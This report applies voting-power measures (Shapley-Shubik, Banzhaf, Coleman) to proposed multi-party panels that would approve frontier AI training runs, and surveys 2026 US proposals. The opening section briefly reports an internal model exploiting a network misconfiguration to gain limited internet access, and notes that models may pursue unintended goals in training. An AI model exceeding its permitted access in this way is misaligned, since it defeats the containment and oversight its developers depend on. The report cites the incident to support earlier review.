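# Measuring Voting Power in Multi-Party Approval of Frontier AI Training Runs When Reviewers' Votes Are Correlated

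## The approval panel and the idea of voting power

Voting power is a member's ability to change a group's decision. It depends less on how many votes the member holds than on the rule that turns votes into a decision, and since the 1940s researchers have developed ways to calculate it from the rule alone. They have mostly studied parliaments, councils of states and electoral colleges. The same methods apply to a panel, so far only proposed, on which an AI company, a government and outside auditors would vote on whether the company may train its next large model.

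### What the panel would approve

A frontier training run is the computation that produces a new AI model at or beyond the current limit of capability. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes runs that take months and use a large fraction of a company's computing power, so the few companies that can afford them do only one or two a year. Lawmakers usually set the threshold for regulation by the size of the computation, because nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists. The common threshold is 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications a chip performs. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about a fifth of that. Even now, only the largest runs reach the threshold, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (ARI, 2026), a blueprint for US federal law. The bill text in *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep.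 Trahan, 2026) uses the same figure and covers any developer that has "initiated the training" of such a model, so its duties can begin before a finished model exists to inspect.

Under most proposals, outside review happens only when a model is about to be released. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, for instance, calls for a mandatory evaluation that answers the question "Is this model safe to release?" The nonprofit evaluator METR argued in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that this is too late to prevent several kinds of harm. Thieves can steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, as soon as they exist. Employees can misuse the model in-house. The model may also pursue unintended goals during training. Withdrawing a model from the public can end the risk of public misuse, but the company still holds weights worth stealing,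 even if it does no further training.

Companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) describes a case from September 2026 in which an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. Lorica mentions no damage, but a review at release would have come too late to prevent the incident.

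Reviewers who decide before training have worse evidence than reviewers at release, because they must rely on forecasts instead of testing the model. Belfield suggests that developers might submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence about expected capabilities, security details and testing plans. In time, regulators might require advance approval, as they do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Reviewers will probably want help judging a long document about a model that does not yet exist, and they may well turn to the same source for it.

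### Why more than one party

One regulator could make the decision alone. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarizes a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and review processes in place. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the result as a permitting process. But every candidate for sole judge has a known weakness, and Lorica names most of these weaknesses. A developer that assesses its own models has an interest in passing them. Government agencies will struggle to hire enough people who understand the systems. Private testing firms may develop the same conflict of interest as the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the banks whose securities they rated.

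*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) considers sharing the "start switch" among several parties, such as regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The parties would hold digital votes and vetoes, and AI chips would begin a large job only after every party had signed it cryptographically. The idea is based on the permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon that several authorized people must open together. A shared switch would stop a lone actor from taking a step whose harms fall on everybody.

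Multi-party approval would also give enormous power to each party that can veto a run. Sastry and colleagues concede this and point out that well-meant vetoes have blocked desirable projects before, including some that served the aims behind the vetoes. Voters would also need to know enough about the run to judge it, and some of that information is commercially sensitive. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think that only extreme scenarios might justify it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the cryptographic version the lowest of four feasibility ratings. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled who would choose the signatories or what should happen when one does not respond.

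Ansari also records that the proposals count signatures differently. Some require a signature from every party, while another would require signatures from only a majority of a fixed set of governments. With three or more parties, a single party can stop a run under unanimity but not under majority rule.

### A panel of five

An example panel has a developer D, a government G and three auditors, A1, A2 and A3. Each casts one vote, yes or no. A training run goes ahead if D, G and at least two of the auditors vote yes.

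That last sentence is the panel's approval rule. An approval rule lists which sets of yes votes are enough to approve, and game theorists call it a simple game. A winning coalition is a set of members whose yes votes are enough, whether or not they agreed to vote together. This panel has four winning coalitions: D and G with A1 and A2, with A1 and A3, with A2 and A3, or with all three auditors. Five members can vote yes or no in 32 different combinations, so the other 28 end in refusal.

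D and G belong to all four winning coalitions, so each has a veto, meaning that no coalition can win without that member. No single auditor has a veto, but any two auditors can block a run by both voting no.

The opposite extreme is the null player, a member whose vote never changes the outcome under the approval rule. The panel has no null player, but it would gain one if an expert adviser were given a sixth seat and a recorded vote while the rule stayed the same. The advisory board in the bill from Sanders and Casar would also be a null player if it sat on such a panel. An adviser may still persuade the other members, but voting power in the technical sense doesn't include persuasion.

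The vote of a member who neither holds a veto nor is a null player matters only sometimes. A member is critical when changing that member's vote alone would change the outcome. Five of the 32 divisions show how this varies.

| Members who say yes | Outcome | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| D, G, A1, A2, A3 | approved | D, G |
| D, G, A1, A2 | approved | D, G, A1, A2 |
| D, G, A1 | refused | A2, A3 |
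| D, A1, A2, A3 | refused | G |
| A1, A2, A3 | refused | nobody |

In the last row, D and G both use their vetoes, but neither is critical, because the run would still fail if only one of them withdrew its veto.

Another way to identify a decisive vote is to suppose that a clerk calls the members one after another and each says yes. The member whose yes first makes the total sufficient for approval is pivotal. In the order A1, D, A3, G, A2, the pivotal member is G. In the order D, G, A1, A2, A3, it is A2. Every ordering has exactly one pivotal member, whereas a division of votes can have several critical members or none. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) uses "pivotal" and "critical" as synonyms, which is harmless in many settings. They need separate meanings here because one of the two best-known measures of power counts the orderings in which a member is pivotal, and the other counts the divisions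 in which a member is critical.

### Weight is not power

Each panel member has one vote, but their power is plainly unequal. Voters with different numbers of votes can also have equal power. In *A Characterization of Voting Power for Discrete Weight Distributions*, Bachrach, Filmus and colleagues (2016) imagine a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2, with 50 votes needed to pass a bill. No party can pass a bill alone, but any two can, since even 49 and 2 make 51, so all three have equal power.

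Counting orderings gives the same result. Three parties can be ordered in six ways, and the second party always completes the majority. Each party comes second in two of the six orderings, so each is pivotal in a third of them.

All this depends on the quota. If it rises from 50 to 52, a coalition of 49 plus 2 is no longer enough, so the two large parties need each other. The third party keeps all its seats but becomes a null player, because its votes can no longer change the outcome.

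In the Council of the early European Economic Community, Luxembourg had a vote but no power over decisions that needed 12 of the 17 votes with no further condition. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, the Netherlands and Belgium two each, and Luxembourg one. Luxembourg's vote could make a difference only if the other states in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because each of them had an even number. Luxembourg still looked generously treated, since, as the Numbers and Shapes post *Voting power* points out, West Germany had some 160 times its population and only four times its votes. If there had been a seventh state with one vote, the others could have reached 11, and Luxembourg would have had some power.

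So a law that gives auditors "a vote" on training runs has not yet settled how much say they have.

### Where the measures come from

Lionel Penrose proposed the first measure of voting power in 1946, but few people noticed. His measure was the chance that a member's vote is decisive if every division of the other votes is equally likely. In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik's *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* proposed a way to assess the division of power in a legislature or committee before any particular vote, and applied it to the United States Congress, among other cases. The Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all orderings of the members in which a given member is pivotal. John Banzhaf, a lawyer, independently arrived at essentially Penrose's idea in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965). The Banzhaf measure is the probability that a member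 is critical when all others vote yes or no independently with probability one half. According to Napel, Douglas Rae and James Coleman each rediscovered it within six years. Felsenthal and Machover argue in *Voting Power Measurement* (2004) that this repeated reinvention did lasting damage because it confused influence over a decision with the value of a player's share in a prize.

Both measures ignore the issue being voted on and who the voters are. Napel grants that they may therefore help little in predicting a specific vote. They are useful for comparing voting rules and for designing one before anyone knows which proposals will come up.

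Researchers still apply voting power indices to real institutions. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) examines the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund. It uses only the Banzhaf measure, citing evidence that the Shapley-Shubik index understates the largest member's influence in bodies with a few big shareholders and many small ones. A five-member panel does not have many small members, so that objection does not directly apply. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes to track differences in power among the organizations that shape AI, which is a much broader subject than voting power. Nobody appears to have published an application of the Shapley-Shubik index to the approval of training runs. The results for the five-member panel are therefore calculated from general theorems about voting rules, not from records of real votes.

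### Votes that move together

The Banzhaf measure treats the other members' votes as independent coin tosses. Napel points out that this excludes any common bias and any partial dependence of one vote on another. The assumption therefore does not fit auditors who consult the same source before they vote.

Suppose A1 and A2 both read a report from the same AI evaluator, an AI system that tests or judges a model or a safety case. Each votes yes half the time. If they decided independently, they would agree on 50 proposals in 100. Now suppose each follows the report's verdict with probability 0.8, independently of the other, and otherwise votes as if by a coin toss. They both follow the report on 64 proposals in 100 and agree on all of those. They also agree by chance on half of the other 36, for a total of 82.

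Correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly two members' votes tend to agree, on a scale from -1 to 1. It is 0 when the votes are independent, 1 when they always agree, and negative when the members tend to oppose each other. For these two auditors, ρ is 0.64. If both always followed the report, ρ would be 1 and they would form a bloc, a group whose members always vote alike.

Two careful auditors who never share a document will still agree often if most safety cases are clearly good or clearly bad, so a high ρ does not prove that anything has gone wrong. If the auditors rely on the same evaluator, they could also both make the same mistake for the same reason.

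It also changes the position of A3, who has not read the report. If D and G approve, A3's vote matters only when A1 and A2 disagree, which they now seldom do. The approval rule has not changed, so neither has the Shapley-Shubik index, which depends only on the rule. Whose vote decides whether the run goes ahead, and does the answer change when votes are correlated?

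## Writing an approval procedure down as a voting rule

To calculate whose vote decides, an analyst first has to turn the approval procedure into a list of winning coalitions. Laws and company policies rarely contain such a list. They set out reviews, certificates, waiting periods and emergency powers, and a small change of wording in any of these can give a government a veto or take it away. The four steps are listing the parties, separating those who decide from those who advise, listing the smallest winning coalitions, and recording the deadlines, default outcomes and appeals.

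### From a procedure to a list

A rule covers one decision. Permission to start training and permission to release the model are separate decisions, even if the same people make both. Belfield treats them as different stages of regulation, with independent tests of the finished model before regulators authorize its deployment. A government could have a veto over release but no say over training, and a merged rule would hide that.

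A party is anyone who can give a separate answer, so two offices do not always count as two parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a division of the US Commerce Department, tests new AI models. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although most proposals still use the old name. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Suppose a future panel had one seat for the centre and another for the White House. If the White House could tell the centre how to vote, the two seats would count as one party.

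A party is a decider if, in at least one situation, its answer alone determines whether the run may go ahead. Every other party is an adviser, regardless of its expertise or effort. A laboratory that spends three months on tests and writes a 400-page report is an adviser if the developer may lawfully ignore the result. A junior official whose signature the law requires is a decider.

The deciders and their winning coalitions form a simple game if a run fails when no decider votes yes, a run passes when every decider votes yes, and an extra yes vote never turns an approval into a refusal. Let N be the set of deciders and W the collection of winning coalitions. The conditions are then ∅ ∉ W, N ∈ W, and T ∈ W whenever S ∈ W and S ⊆ T ⊆ N.

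Because of the third condition, the analyst needs to list only the smallest winning coalitions, those that stop winning if any member leaves. The five-member panel has four winning coalitions but only three smallest ones, because the coalition of all five members still wins if one auditor leaves.

Many laws specify who can stop a run but not who must approve it. The analyst can work out the second from the first. A blocking group is a set of members whose no votes are enough to stop the run, and a coalition wins exactly when it contains at least one member of every blocking group. On the panel, the smallest blocking groups are D alone, G alone and each of the three pairs of auditors. A winning coalition therefore needs D, G and at least one auditor from each pair. Any two auditors are enough, but one is not, because the other two form a pair that doesn't include the first.

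The list doesn't show how long each party has to answer, what happens if a party never answers, or who can overturn the result. The analyst has to write these rules down alongside the list, and they can matter as much as the list itself.

### Wording that gives or removes power

The developer has a veto, whether or not the law mentions one, because no run takes place unless the developer asks for it. It therefore belongs to every winning coalition, even though most proposals treat it as an applicant whom others judge. The veto is trivial if the only worry is that the developer is too keen to train. It becomes important when reviewers can attach conditions, because a developer that can decline to go ahead can press for easier ones.

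An evaluator that cannot block a decision is a null player, however good its report. For example, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a federal law that would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. Developers would publish the findings and explain how they responded. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a deployment, so the only minimal winning coalition is the developer alone.

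Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup of that blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that an evaluator without power to withhold permission is not really a gate. Khan compares it to a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a disclosure requirement. A company that ignored a bad finding would still face some pressure, because it would have to do so in public and could later be liable for severe harm. Khan thinks this could work for most risks but not for catastrophic ones, since a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. Neither publicity nor liability belongs in the voting rule, because the developer may still go ahead. The influence of an adviser whom the voters habitually follow does not belong there either, and it needs different tools.

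OpenAI's blueprint also sets a deadline for CAISI. If CAISI misses it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer may deploy without penalty. CAISI has no veto, so the clause removes only its ability to delay deployment. The same clause would weaken a regulator with a veto more, because the developer would no longer need its approval, and the regulator could block deployment only by objecting before the deadline.

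Suppose a government would refuse 10 runs in 100 if it reviewed them all, but finishes only 70 reviews by the deadline. Suppose also that it would refuse the same share of the unfinished reviews as of the finished ones. If silence means no, the government stops 37 runs, including 30 that it has not judged. If silence means yes, it stops only the 7 it has judged unsafe, and 3 runs that it would have refused go ahead. In practice, more than 3 would probably go ahead, since a troubling safety case takes longer to review than an easy one.

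The Shapley-Shubik index cannot reflect this difference. If "yes" means "has not objected by the deadline", the winning coalitions are the same under both defaults, and so are the indices. A regulator with too few staff to object to anything would still be assigned its full index.

Missed deadlines are a realistic worry. Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. Khan notes that a House draft implies about that sum, but still expects hiring to be difficult. Khan argues that automatic permission is weakest when the regulator is most overloaded, and would either match the funding to the volume of evaluations or replace automatic permission with a time-limited extension, during which a company must wait if the regulator hasn't answered. The extension is safer, though a slow regulator could then delay a harmless run. Khan also grants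 that OpenAI's design legitimately aims to avoid placing a single government censor between a company and its release.

The voting rule also depends on who can replace a voter. If D could dismiss an auditor who votes no and hire a more agreeable one, the auditors' votes would in effect belong to D, and the panel's rule would shrink to D and G. ARI expects private verifiers to help with inspections eventually, and it has several safeguards against developers controlling them. Companies would pay their fees through a fund run by the regulator. No verifier could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer, and verifiers would rotate. In the final phase, the developer would choose one of the two verifiers for each type of risk and the government would assign the other.

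Khan suggests a simpler arrangement in which the government does the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier companies to assess. That might be quicker to set up and harder for the industry to capture. But if G employed all three auditors on the five-member panel and could instruct them, D and G would again be the only real voters.

A government that must go to court to stop a run has less power than one whose signature is required for the run to proceed. Under ARI's emergency procedure, senior federal officials could immediately halt development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government petitioned a court to extend it. It would then stay in force while the court considered the case, but lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent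 severe harm.

A "yes" vote here means "let the run continue". While the emergency order does not need the court's agreement, G can stop the run alone, and the smallest winning coalition is D with G. To keep the run stopped after that, G needs the agreement of the court, J. The smallest winning coalitions are then D with G and D with J, so G no longer has a veto. Its Shapley-Shubik index falls from 1/2 to 1/6, because G is pivotal in only one of the six orderings (D, G, J).

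Even 1/6 may be too high. The index treats the court as a free voter, but a judge hears the case only if the government brings it and can rule only on the evidence. If the government's signature were required, it could stop a run by doing nothing, but under ARI's procedure it has to notice the danger, issue an order and file a petition within three days.

Appeals can remove a veto too. Suppose the developer could appeal the panel's refusal to a tribunal, and the tribunal could approve the run itself. D and the tribunal would then form a winning coalition without G, so G would lose its veto. If the tribunal could only send the case back for a new vote, the winning coalitions would not change.

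### Who can stop what in late 2026

The current US federal review is voluntary and concerns release. President Trump set it up on June 2 with the executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). A developer may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the review's provisions authorizes a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model, so the developer decides alone.

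Officials settled the details of the tests at the start of August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). That week, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would exempt lower-cost open models. As of September 10, the White House had not published the framework, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

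Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its contents as voluntary commitments. The first deadlines followed on December 3. The companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

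These auditors will not have votes in the technical sense, because the accord is nonbinding and a company that can leave whenever it likes still decides alone. A board review might have more effect. If a company's board had to approve each run and could refuse, the analyst would replace D with two parties, the management and the board, each with a veto, though both would still belong to the company that wants the run.

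The official testers are also advisers, so they can affect a decision only through what others learn from them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reports that the federal centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the concern that the NSA director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. It recommends outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on the developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, so the assessors might catch errors but would have no voting power.

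Yet on June 12 the government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 that in effect suspended access to the model worldwide. Third Way reports that another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. ARI says the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria, and Third Way says a standing government veto over releases is the status quo.

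D with G is a more accurate rule for release than one based only on the executive order, which would give the government no power. The government can use export law to do what the review procedure does not allow. But the directive concerned a finished model, so it is poor evidence of a veto over training.

An Illinois state law, SB 315, will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This does not by itself give the auditor a vote, because a yearly audit is not a decision about any particular training run.

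Anthropic and OpenAI have given some outside assessors more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Assessors inside a company may learn of a problem long before release. They can report it, but the company still decides what to do.

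Several proposals would give outsiders a veto, mostly at release. Third Way's mandatory review would bar the release of any model that fails it. Either CAISI or a government-licensed private auditor could do the review. A federal agency could be slow and open to interference from the White House, while private auditors would take fees from the companies they audit. In June Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation regulation, under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed. Khan contrasts the proposal with OpenAI's plan on this point.

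Letting a developer choose among auditors would weaken each auditor. With one assigned auditor, the smallest winning coalition is the developer and that auditor, and each has an index of 1/2. If there are three licensed auditors and the developer may take a refused model to another, any one auditor's approval is enough, so none has a veto and each auditor's index is 1/12.

Sponsors proposed the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under the bill, according to Third Way, a private verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development, including training.

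The verifier's power would depend on whether the Secretary needs its report to act. If the Secretary may act on any evidence, the Secretary has a veto and the verifier only advises. If the Secretary may act only after a verifier's report, stopping a run takes both of them, so neither has a veto. Third Way also objects that the bill would not require anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it, so the model would be released if nobody acted.

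None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of the bills would require outside audits of developers of advanced AI.

ARI's plan also covers development and internal use outside the emergency procedure. Each company's safety framework would have to state the conditions for stopping work. If people disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, further development or deployment would halt until they resolved the dispute, so the default during a dispute is no. Private verifiers would remain advisers, because only the government could impose binding consequences.

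In the table, V is the reviewer that Third Way proposes, S is the Secretary of Commerce, and R is a regulator. Every developer can stop its own run.

| Arrangement or proposal | What it covers | Who else can stop it | Smallest winning coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | Testing before release | Nobody | D |
| White House accord | Outside safety monitoring | Nobody | D |
| Export directive on Fable 5 | Access to a finished model | Government | D and G |
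| Illinois SB 315 audits | The company's yearly compliance | Nobody | D |
| Embedded assessors | Work inside the company | Nobody | D |
| OpenAI blueprint | Release | Nobody | D |
| Anthropic proposal, June 2026 | Release | Government | D and G |
| Third Way memo | Release | Reviewer | D and V |
| FRONTIER Act, if S needs no report | Development and release | Secretary of Commerce | D and S |
| ARI emergency order, at first | Development, internal use, release | Government | D and G |
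| ARI emergency order, once in court | The same | Government and court together | D and G; D and J |
| Belfield's pre-approval | Start of training | Regulator | D and R |

Of the procedures listed, only Belfield's pre-approval requires an outsider to approve a run before training begins. Belfield thinks the run should not happen if regulators cannot satisfy themselves that the risks are low enough, so the absence of a decision counts as a refusal. Under the FRONTIER Act and ARI's emergency procedure, the government could interrupt a run, but it would first need a reason to examine it.

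### Votes by share

Several governments might train frontier models together. Belfield explores a partnership led by the United States with allies and companies. Members would have to agree on how to divide the votes, and might weight them by financial contribution. One precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite consortium founded in 1964, where a member's voting share depended on its investment.

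Suppose a leading state holds 52 percent of the votes and three allies hold 16 percent each. The threshold then matters a great deal.

| Share required to approve a run | Smallest winning coalitions | Leader's index | Each ally's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | Leader alone | 1 | 0 |
| Two thirds | Leader and any one ally | 3/4 | 1/12 |
| Three quarters | Leader and any two allies | 1/2 | 1/6 |
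| Nine tenths | All four states | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The allies together hold 48 percent of the votes, so under a simple majority they are all null players. At two thirds, the leader needs the support of any one ally, so no ally has a veto. At nine tenths, every state has a veto and the leader's extra votes give it no advantage. An ally negotiating such a rule should probably care more about the threshold than about another percentage point or two of the votes.

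### The panel as a rule

For the five-member panel, the decision is whether a particular training run may start. D, G, A1, A2 and A3 decide. An AI evaluator whose report they read is an adviser. Each of the three smallest winning coalitions consists of D, G and two auditors. Since approval requires yes votes, a member who misses the deadline counts as a no. Nobody outside the panel can approve a run that it has refused. With 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the whole rule fits on a line:

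approval = D × G × [A1 + A2 + A3 ≥ 2]

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it does not.

A drafter could get the same rule with weighted votes by giving D and G two votes each and every auditor one, and requiring six of the seven votes. Without D or without G, the others have at most five votes. D and G with only one auditor also have five. Giving D and G ten votes each, with a threshold of 22 out of 23, would produce the same winning coalitions.

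The analyst must also decide whether to keep the developer, D, as a voter in the rule. A company that has prepared a safety case and applied for permission will nearly always vote yes. D should stay in the rule if the panel can impose conditions that the company might reject. But if the analyst wants to know which reviewers can stop a run that the company is determined to carry out, D's veto is irrelevant and D's vote can be fixed at yes.

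The rule then reduces to approval by G and at least two of the three auditors. It has the same form as the consortium's rule at three quarters, with G in place of the leading state. G's Shapley-Shubik index is 1/2, because G is pivotal whenever it comes third or fourth in an ordering of the four voters. Each auditor's index is 1/6.

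## Calculating each member's power to block and to carry a decision

If D is free to vote no again, the panel has five voters, and a clerk could call them in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Mathematicians write this product as 5!, or "five factorial". If φᵢ stands for the Shapley-Shubik index of member i, and there are n members:

φᵢ = (number of orders in which i is pivotal) ÷ n!

An auditor can be pivotal only in fourth place. In an earlier place, D, G and another auditor cannot all have voted yet, and in fifth place, the other four have already approved the run. A1 is therefore pivotal when it votes fourth, after D, G and one of the other two auditors. There are two choices for that auditor and six orders for the first three voters, so A1 is pivotal in 12 of the 120 orders, a share of 0.10.

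D is pivotal in more orders. It comes last in 24 orders and is pivotal in all of them, because the run has every other vote but still needs D's. D is also pivotal in fourth place if the last member is an auditor. There are three choices for that auditor and six orders for the three members ahead of D, which adds 18 orders. D is therefore pivotal in 42 of the 120 orders, a share of 0.35. G's share is the same, and the five shares add up to 1.

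Fifteen members have more than a trillion orders, so for larger bodies it is easier to group the orders by who has already voted. Let S be the set of members called before i, and |S| the number of members in it. Then:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!

The sum covers every set S that loses without i and wins with i. The first factorial counts the orderings of the members ahead of i, and the second counts the orderings of those after i.

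On a panel of five, this weight is 1/5 if S has zero or four members, 1/20 if it has one or three, and 1/30 if it has two. D completes four sets: G with each of the three pairs of auditors, and G with all three auditors. Their weights add up to 3 × 1/20 + 1/5 = 0.35. A1 completes two sets, {D, G, A2} and {D, G, A3}, whose weights add up to 2 × 1/20 = 0.10.

### A check on the Security Council

The United Nations Security Council has the same structure on a larger scale. A resolution needs yes votes from nine of the 15 members and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Napel treats this as a yes-or-no rule by ignoring abstentions, although they matter in practice.

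A non-permanent member is pivotal only in ninth place, after all five permanent members and three of the other nine non-permanent ones. There are 84 ways to choose those three, and each resulting set has weight 8! × 6! ÷ 15!, or 1/45,045. Each non-permanent member's index is therefore 84/45,045, about 0.0019. The ten non-permanent members together have less than 2 percent of the total, and the permanent members divide the rest equally, at about 0.196 each. Adding up the sets that a permanent member completes gives the same figure.

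A permanent member's index is about 105 times a non-permanent member's, while on the training panel, D's index is only 3.5 times an auditor's. The panel has two vetoes instead of five, and it needs votes from most of its auditors, whereas the Council needs votes from only four of its ten non-permanent members.

### Counting divisions instead of orders

The Banzhaf measure is the probability that a member is critical when the other four each vote by tossing a fair coin. Those four votes have 16 equally likely combinations. D is critical if G and at least two auditors vote yes, which happens in 4 of the 16, so D's measure is 0.25. A1 is critical if D and G both vote yes and A2 and A3 disagree, which happens in 2 of the 16, so A1's measure is 0.125.

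These events can happen together, so their probabilities need not add up to 1. Here they add up to 7/8. Dividing each probability by that total gives shares of 2/7 for D and 1/7 for an auditor, but Napel warns that the shares no longer have a clear meaning as probabilities.

The Banzhaf measure also determines how often members get the result they voted for. If all five vote by tossing fair coins, a null player agrees with the outcome half the time, and any other member agrees with probability 1/2 plus half its Banzhaf measure. That probability is 5/8 for D and 9/16 for an auditor. Most of this success is luck, because when an auditor votes no, the run would usually be refused even if it had voted yes.

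D has twice an auditor's power by the Banzhaf measure and 3.5 times by the Shapley-Shubik index. The ratios differ almost entirely because of the situation in which everyone except D has said yes. The Banzhaf measure counts this as one of 16 equally weighted divisions. The Shapley-Shubik index gives it a weight of 1/5, because D comes last in a fifth of all orders and, having a veto, is always pivotal there. An auditor in last place is never pivotal. The two measures differ much more on the Security Council, where the Banzhaf measure is about 0.052 for a permanent member and 0.005 for a non-permanent one, a ratio of 10, compared with 105 by the Shapley-Shubik index.

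Napel notes that the two methods never rank two members in opposite orders if the rule can be written with weights and a threshold, as the panel's can. A drafter can therefore use either method to find out whether G has more power than an auditor, but the choice matters when measuring how much more.

### Blocking and carrying

Neither number distinguishes a member's power to stop runs from its power to get them approved. The sociologist James Coleman measured these separately in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), as the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it. He also measured the power of the whole body to act. His measures count each possible set of yes votes once, whatever the order of voting.

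Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices*, sets out the formulas. Let w be the number of winning coalitions and c the number of them in which a given member is critical. The same c also counts the losing coalitions that would win if the member joined, since each is a winning coalition with that member taken out. Then:

power to prevent = c ÷ w

power to initiate = c ÷ (2ⁿ − w)

power to act = w ÷ 2ⁿ

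The panel has 32 possible coalitions, of which 4 win and 28 lose. D is critical in all four winning coalitions, so D's power to prevent is 1. A1 is critical in the two that include exactly one other auditor, so A1's power to prevent is 1/2. D could turn 4 of the 28 losing coalitions into winning ones by joining them, so D's power to initiate is 1/7. A1 could turn 2, so A1's power to initiate is 1/14. Twelve of the losing coalitions already contain D, because no member can force an approval alone.

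The panel's power to act is 4/32, or 12.5 percent. This doesn't predict how many runs the panel would approve, because it assumes that each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, which isn't true of a developer that has just applied for permission. It can be used to compare voting rules. In *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, Petróczy and Csató (2026) put the figure at 13.2 percent for the Council, where a proposal normally needs the support of 15 of the 27 states with 65 percent of the population. They calculate that other thresholds could raise this to 20.8 percent without changing any state's Shapley-Shubik index by more than 3.5 percent. A body's power to act can therefore change substantially with little effect on how power is shared among its members.

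Two other rules for the same five members show what the indices can hide. The first requires all five votes for approval. The second is very lenient and lets a run go ahead if either D or G approves, or if any two auditors do.

| Rule and member | Shapley-Shubik | Banzhaf | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's rule: D or G | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1 | 1/7 |
| Panel's rule: each auditor | 0.10 | 0.125 | 1/2 | 1/14 |
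| All five must agree: each member | 0.20 | 0.0625 | 1 | 1/31 |
| Lenient rule: D or G | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1/7 | 1 |
| Lenient rule: each auditor | 0.10 | 0.125 | 1/14 | 1/2 |

The lenient rule approves 28 of the 32 coalitions and the panel's rule approves 4, yet each member's Shapley-Shubik index and Banzhaf measure are the same under both. An index of 0.35 could belong to a government that can stop any run or to one that can authorize any run by itself. This is a serious omission for a panel meant to prevent catastrophes, so anyone who publishes the index for such a panel should also publish each member's power to prevent.

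The two indices can also move in opposite directions. If the law required all three auditors to agree instead of two, each auditor would gain a veto. The auditor's Shapley-Shubik index would double, from 0.10 to 0.20, but the Banzhaf measure would halve, from 0.125 to 0.0625. Each auditor could block any approval, but the other four members would all agree so seldom that there would be fewer approvals to block. The last two columns show both the rise in the power to prevent and the fall in the power to initiate, which makes them more useful here than either index.

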